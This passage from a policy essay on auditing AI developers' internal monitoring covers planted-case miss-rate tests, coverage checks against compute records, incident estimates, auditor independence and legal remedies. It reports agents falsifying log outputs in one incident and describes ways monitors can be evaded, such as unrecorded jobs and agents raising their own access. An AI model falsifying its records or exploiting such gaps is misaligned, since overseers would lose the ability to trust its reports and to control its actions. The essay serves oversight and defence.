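| Decision | "Appropriate escalation" | The engineer on call decides within 30 minutes whether to pause the agent, and the head of safety reviews every decision not to pause within 24 hours |
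| Records | "We keep logs" | Logs, alerts and decisions go immediately to storage that neither agents nor the engineers can alter, and stay there for five years |

The records need protection because the other checks depend on them. In the July incident, agents falsified some of the outputs in their logs. A developer can copy each log, as the system writes it, to storage that accepts additions but no changes. It can also calculate a hash of each day's logs, a short code that would be different if anyone edited them, and give it to the auditor that evening. A year later, the auditor can recalculate the hash to check whether the logs have changed. Neither measure helps if a log was false when the system wrote it.

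*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes one format for the internal-use reports that California and New York require. The format would also suit the EU's rules. A developer would use it to argue that its model is safe to use internally, with evidence about whether the model has the means, motive and opportunity to do serious harm.

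Monitoring is part of the evidence about opportunity. The developer would describe what its monitors look for, how often they run and who reviews the results. If the monitor is itself an AI model, the developer would report what share of known bad behaviors it flags and how often it raises false alarms. Under the guide, the developer would also report how much AI-written code enters production without human review, and whether agents can increase their own access.

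A developer would update the report every three months, or within 14 days if a riskier model or a serious incident undermined its earlier argument. It would explain any evidence it left out and present the strongest arguments against its own conclusion. Delaney and colleagues say this goes beyond the legal minimum. The guide sets no pass mark, and a developer that picks its own "known bad behaviors" can pick easy ones, so an auditor needs tests that the developer doesn't control.

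### Planting known cases

An auditor can measure a miss rate by having agents attempt forbidden actions in a harmless form, such as switching off the logging on a server that holds only dummy data. The auditor does not warn the staff who run the monitor. A case counts as caught only if it reaches the head of safety by the deadline, so the test covers the software, the engineer and the escalation together.

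Suppose the developer catches 59 cases out of 59. If its process missed 5% of such cases, the probability of catching all 59 would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. A higher miss rate would make a perfect score even less likely. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the developer must catch 299 out of 299, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%.

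If the process misses one of the 59 cases, the auditor can conclude only that its miss rate is below about 7.8%. To allow one miss and still show a rate below 5%, the auditor needs 93 cases. The larger test is also less likely to fail a good process. On the 59-case test, a process that misses only 2% of cases has about a 30% chance of a perfect score.

The auditor should fix the number of cases and the number of permitted misses in advance. On a 59-case test, a process that misses 5% of cases has about a 39% chance of at least one perfect score in ten attempts. If a developer could repeat the test and report only its best result, that result would be weak evidence that detection works.

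The arithmetic holds only if the cases are independent and resemble real problems. Fifty-nine copies of one trick are little more than one test. If the auditor instead uses five kinds of attack with about 12 cases each, catching every case of one kind supports only the claim that the miss rate for that kind is below 22%. Staff may also be unusually careful if they recognize the planted cases, perhaps because they all arrive during the auditor's visit.

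The hardest problem is that an agent told to misbehave may be clumsier than one with harmful aims of its own. Auditors can reduce this gap by using models that researchers have trained to sabotage work or deceive people. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic has tested its own monitoring with such models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a related idea called oversight red-teaming, in which a company directs an AI system to subvert its research and checks whether its everyday oversight detects the attempt. But auditors can plant only attacks that someone has already thought of, and the next model may invent a new one.

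A monitor that flags every session would catch all 59 cases, so the auditor also has to count false alarms and check whether staff kept up with genuine alerts during the same weeks. A few people at the developer need to know about the test so they can stop it if something goes wrong, but they shouldn't work on the monitor. An Illinois auditor might need the developer's permission to run the test.

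### Checking coverage against computing records

Planted cases reveal little about servers where the auditor didn't plant any. To measure how much activity the monitor covers, the auditor needs a record of that activity from another source. The best source is probably the scheduler, the software that assigns work to the developer's chips.

Suppose the scheduler shows that internal models used a million chip-hours in March, while the monitor's logs account for 920,000. The auditor asks the developer to explain the other 80,000. If 50,000 of those went to a training run in which no agent acted, they are excluded from the total, and the remaining 30,000 count as unmonitored. Coverage is then 920,000 out of 950,000, or about 97%.

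The auditor can also draw jobs at random from the scheduler and look for each one in the monitor's logs. Sampling from the monitor's logs instead would not reveal unmonitored jobs, because the logs contain only monitored sessions. The same arithmetic applies as for planted cases. If the auditor draws 299 jobs and finds all of them in the logs, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than 1% of jobs are missing.

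If coverage is 97% and the miss rate is 5%, the process catches about 92% of problems, but only if problems are spread evenly across sessions, which they probably aren't. OpenAI's monitors, for example, didn't cover the tests that the July attack came from. Auditors should therefore report coverage separately for the riskiest work, such as sessions in which staff have switched off a model's safeguards.

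This test fails if the scheduler's records are incomplete. A research team might rent chips from another company or run its agents on a competitor's model. The auditor can look for such spending in the developer's invoices, which a different department keeps. An agent that had taken over a server might run jobs that the scheduler never recorded. If customers and staff share chips, someone could label internal sessions as customer traffic.

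A monitor can also receive a session without examining it properly, as happened with Zelle payments at TD Bank. The auditor should therefore plant some cases in areas that the developer says its monitor covers but that rarely produce alerts.

### Estimating what nobody found

Neither of these tests measures how many real incidents the developer has missed. Serious incidents are probably too rare for an auditor to estimate that number by rereading a random sample of sessions. If one session in 100,000 contains a serious problem, an auditor who rereads 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of finding one.

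Comparing two ways of finding incidents can help. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then checking how many fish in a later catch carry the mark. An auditor could do the same with the automated monitor and staff reports. Suppose that over a year the monitor finds 60 incidents, staff report 40, and 24 of these are the same incidents. The monitor found 24 of the 40 that staff knew about, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all incidents, its 60 finds imply a total of 100:

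60 × 40 ÷ 24 = 100

The two channels together found 60 + 40 − 24, or 76 different incidents, so an estimated 24 went unseen.

The estimate depends on the channels being independent, meaning that staff are no more likely to notice an incident the monitor catches than one it misses. In practice, both channels will tend to catch conspicuous incidents and miss subtle ones, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose there were another 50 incidents that neither channel could detect. The true total would be 150, but the calculation would still give 100.

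The estimate can also be too high if staff don't report incidents they know the monitor has flagged, because this shrinks the overlap. With 12 incidents in common instead of 24, the estimate doubles to 200. Both channels must also use the same definition of an incident and cover the same sessions and dates, and someone has to match the two lists correctly.

Even if every assumption holds, chance leaves a 95% range of roughly 80 to 120 incidents in this example. The estimate is less reliable when the counts are small. If the monitor finds six incidents and staff find four, the estimate is 12 if two incidents appear in both sets, but eight if three do.

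A regulator shouldn't fine a developer on the basis of this estimate, because it is easy to manipulate. A manager could ask staff to file a report whenever the monitor flags something. If 38 of their 40 reports repeated the monitor's findings, the estimate would fall to about 63 incidents, with only one unseen. The method is more useful as a warning, because a high estimate of unseen incidents is a good reason to investigate. A low estimate is reassuring only if the channels work in very different ways, and two AI monitors built on the same model would probably share blind spots.

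### Who would run the tests

Whoever runs these tests needs access to live systems and no reason to want a good score. Most proposals are more convincing on one of these requirements, access or independence, than on the other.

A developer's own internal auditors would have the easiest access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a team that reports directly to the board. The team could audit the models, the systems around them (such as logging, access controls and incident response) or the governance above them (such as who can stop a release). Audits of models go out of date fastest and cost the most. Audits of the surrounding systems last longer and need fewer AI specialists, which helps here because all three tests are mainly of this kind.

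Gomez and colleagues favor a mixed team in which a chief audit executive employed by the company brings in outside specialists and controls how much each one can see. Internal auditors could check coverage every month, which few outsiders could do. But internal auditors work for the company they audit, and those at TD Bank missed the bank's largest gap.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes audits by outside firms, graded into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence they can support. At AAL-1, the best of current practice, the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides. AAL-2 requires more access to confidential information and covers the whole company. Bodkin and colleagues note that such an audit would take months and include staff interviews. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. The paper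 recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

The three tests would fit best at AAL-2. They should expose a careless developer, but a determined one could forge its computing records and still pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation. Illinois has no comparable body to stop an audit firm from planting 59 easy cases.

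California has started to license outside auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026 (StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026)). SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks.

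The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, lets these organizations charge the developers they assess market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. It explicitly leaves audits voluntary. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognized standard is relevant but not conclusive. An early version of the bill would have created a presumption that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Dropping that presumption was sensible, because developers would have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

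California's AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from auditing the controls a developer needs to comply with state law (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)). According to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and the agency can remove violators from the register and refer them to the attorney general. The first audits under Illinois's SB 315 cover 2028, so they could begin before California's register exists.

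*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, advises California on putting SB 53 into practice. It supports letting companies design their own safeguards while government bodies verify their claims. It recommends that California build its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also identifies early decisions that will matter for years, such as how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. This is good advice, but SB 53 doesn't assign anyone to verify companies' claims. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification, the state might enforce the act only in egregious cases.

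ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a federal system that would take the choice of auditor partly away from developers. The first of its three phases would use government examiners, because ARI thinks no healthy market in private verifiers exists. In the second, each developer would also choose an accredited private verifier for each type of risk. In the third, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another. Officials would keep doing some examinations and would decide in every phase whether a developer's framework was good enough.

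Developers would pay into a fund that the regulator controls. Verifiers would rotate, and none could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. These rules address the dependence on clients that corrupted pollution audits in Gujarat. A marked difference between the two verifiers' findings, such as 59 out of 59 from the developer's verifier and 48 from the government's, would trigger a review to explain the gap. This plan is the hardest to carry out because it needs a new federal law and a government team with rare skills.

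Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing how well staff understand their own research. Independent auditors, preferably based inside the company, would choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, as in a thesis defense. The staff would have to answer without using AI. Between them, they would need a thorough understanding of the design and a good grasp of the results, but they wouldn't have to explain model behavior that no one in the field can explain. If they failed, work on that research and any release that depended on it would stop until they fixed the problem.

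Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its Claude models led 26% of its research and development work, meaning they did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. A supervisor can approve such work without understanding it. The same audit could therefore test whether an engineer who closes an alert can explain what the agent was doing. But an engineer who can explain the work may still miss a hidden fault in it, and grading explanations would take more judgment than counting planted cases.

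| Proposal | Who chooses the auditor | Access | Cost and payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assurance Levels | The developer, under terms meant to prevent shopping for a lenient auditor | Confidential records and staff, increasing with each level | Months of work at AAL-2; alternatives to payment by the developer still to be explored |
| Internal audit | The developer, with a reporting line to the board | Potentially everything, in tiers | The developer pays; audits of models cost the most |
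| California's private verifiers | The developer, if it wants an audit | No right of access in SB 813 | The developer may pay market rates |
| ARI's plan | Government examiners first; later the developer and the government choose one verifier each | Testing of models and inspection of safety practices | Developers pay through a regulator's fund; government teams need their own budget |
| Audits of staff understanding | Independent of the team under review | Research work and the people responsible for it | Staff time, limited by auditing only a sample |

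A developer could combine some of these. Its internal auditors could reconcile computing records every month. An outside firm that the developer didn't choose could plant cases and recheck a sample of the internal auditors' work.

### Secrecy, scarce auditors and vague promises

Developers can reasonably worry that an auditor who learns how to get past a monitor might leak the method. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Gomez and colleagues also suggest secure rooms, time limits on access, and limits on how much auditors can retrieve. Delaney and colleagues point out that developers may also need to keep details away from AI systems that could use them to misbehave.

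Secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold the results. Reporting that a developer caught 55 of 59 planted cases and monitors 97% of internal use reveals little about how to evade the monitor. A breakdown by type of attack would reveal more, so the developer could send the breakdown to the regulator in confidence and publish only the totals.

The shortage of auditors is more serious. In June the EU appointed 60 independent experts to advise on the AI Act, as Stan (2026) notes in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, but developers also want to hire experts who can design convincing attacks. An audit firm would also have to charge for AI credits, which OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators for free. Regulators can start with coverage, which ordinary IT auditors should be able to check after some training. Since there are only a few large developers, a small expert team could write planted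 cases for all of them.

Any standard for AI audits could be out of date within months. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit may describe a model that the developer has replaced three times. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes attaching conditions to each finding and letting the finding lapse when they no longer hold. A score of 59 out of 59 might lapse as soon as the developer changes its monitor or gives its agents a new tool. The auditor could then run the test again with new cases. The Business Software Alliance, the software industry's trade association, opposed California's two bills partly because national and international standards were still developing. Unsettled standards are a good reason not to prescribe a particular monitor, but a much weaker reason not to measure how many planted cases a monitor misses, because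 the calculation is the same for any technology.

Companies can also use lawyers to keep bad results confidential. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. A developer could have its law firm commission the tests and then withhold the report as privileged. Privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn* (1981), so the logs would remain available. But a regulator would have to repeat the analysis, and might be unable to without the list of planted cases. A law could prevent most of this by requiring the tests and the records, and by making the auditor report directly to the regulator.

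A softer approach would make it less risky for developers to be candid. Under ARI's plan, developers would file regular reports on how far AI has automated their research. They would be penalized for knowingly false statements and missing records in those reports, but protected if they corrected their own errors in good faith, and never punished just for making a truthful disclosure. Extending these rules to test results would weaken the disincentive to look that Arlen and Kraakman identified. The protection shouldn't cover a developer that discloses the same fault every year without fixing it.

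The best-supported objection is that binding commitments, like those under SB 53, will make companies promise less. Regulators could address this by requiring every developer to report the same figures, such as coverage and the miss rate on planted cases, regardless of its commitments. New York's AI office might be able to do this through its power over reporting rules. ARI would go further and set minimum standards that the regulator could raise but never lower. Developers would then gain nothing by writing vague frameworks. However, officials might set the minimum too low, and developers might treat it as a target.

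### A ladder of remedies

A failed test needs a consequence that officials will use in ordinary cases, unlike the penalties that Gujarat's pollution board saved for extreme ones. A regulator could announce a series of steps in advance. For example, a developer that missed more than one of 93 planted cases might get 30 days to fix the fault before a test with new cases. If it failed again, it would pay a fine for each day until it passed. After a third failure, it couldn't run the affected agents until it passed.

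Current law provides only some of the steps:

| Remedy | When it might fit | Does current law provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Order to correct a fault and retest | The auditor finds servers that the monitor doesn't cover | The EU can call on a developer to reduce a risk. SB 53 itself provides only a fine |
| Closer reporting | Alerts go unread for weeks | The EU can demand documents. New York's office can write reporting rules |
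| Fine | The developer fails repeatedly or hides results | Yes, in the EU and all three states, up to a maximum |
| Monitor or auditor whom officials choose | The developer's own figures prove unreliable | The EU can appoint experts to evaluate a model. In the states, it would probably take a settlement or a court order |
| Limit on a particular internal use | Agents keep working where nobody monitors them | Not clearly. A court might order it |
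| Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | The model is too dangerous for its safeguards | Only in the EU |
| Emergency halt to development or use | Severe harm is imminent | No state AI law provides it, and EU powers mainly concern models on the market |

American officials can therefore fine developers but can take few milder or stronger steps. SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, according to the law firm ZwillGen. SB 53 left this requirement out. California has had to rely on older laws to seek an order that changes how OpenAI works.

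Officials' lack of power over internal use matters most for detection. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's research agents work on servers whose logs nobody reads. Recalling the public model wouldn't help, and a $1 million fine might cost the developer less than a week's delay. The proportionate remedy is to keep agents off those servers until the monitor covers the servers. The developer could continue the rest of its research, so officials should be less reluctant to impose this than to stop a release.

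ARI proposes the strongest remedy, an emergency power to stop development, internal use or release. Only senior federal officials named in the law could use it. An order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the order would also lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period. The limits matter because a mistaken halt could be very expensive and an official could abuse the power to favor a competitor. ARI says the Trump administration already regularly blocks frontier model releases on criteria it hasn't specified, which gives developers less protection than a written rule and a judge would.

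If a developer failed to detect planted cases, that alone would rarely justify an emergency halt, because it shows that the developer might miss an attack, not that one is under way. The result could still help a court decide how far to trust the developer's assurance that it has the problem under control.
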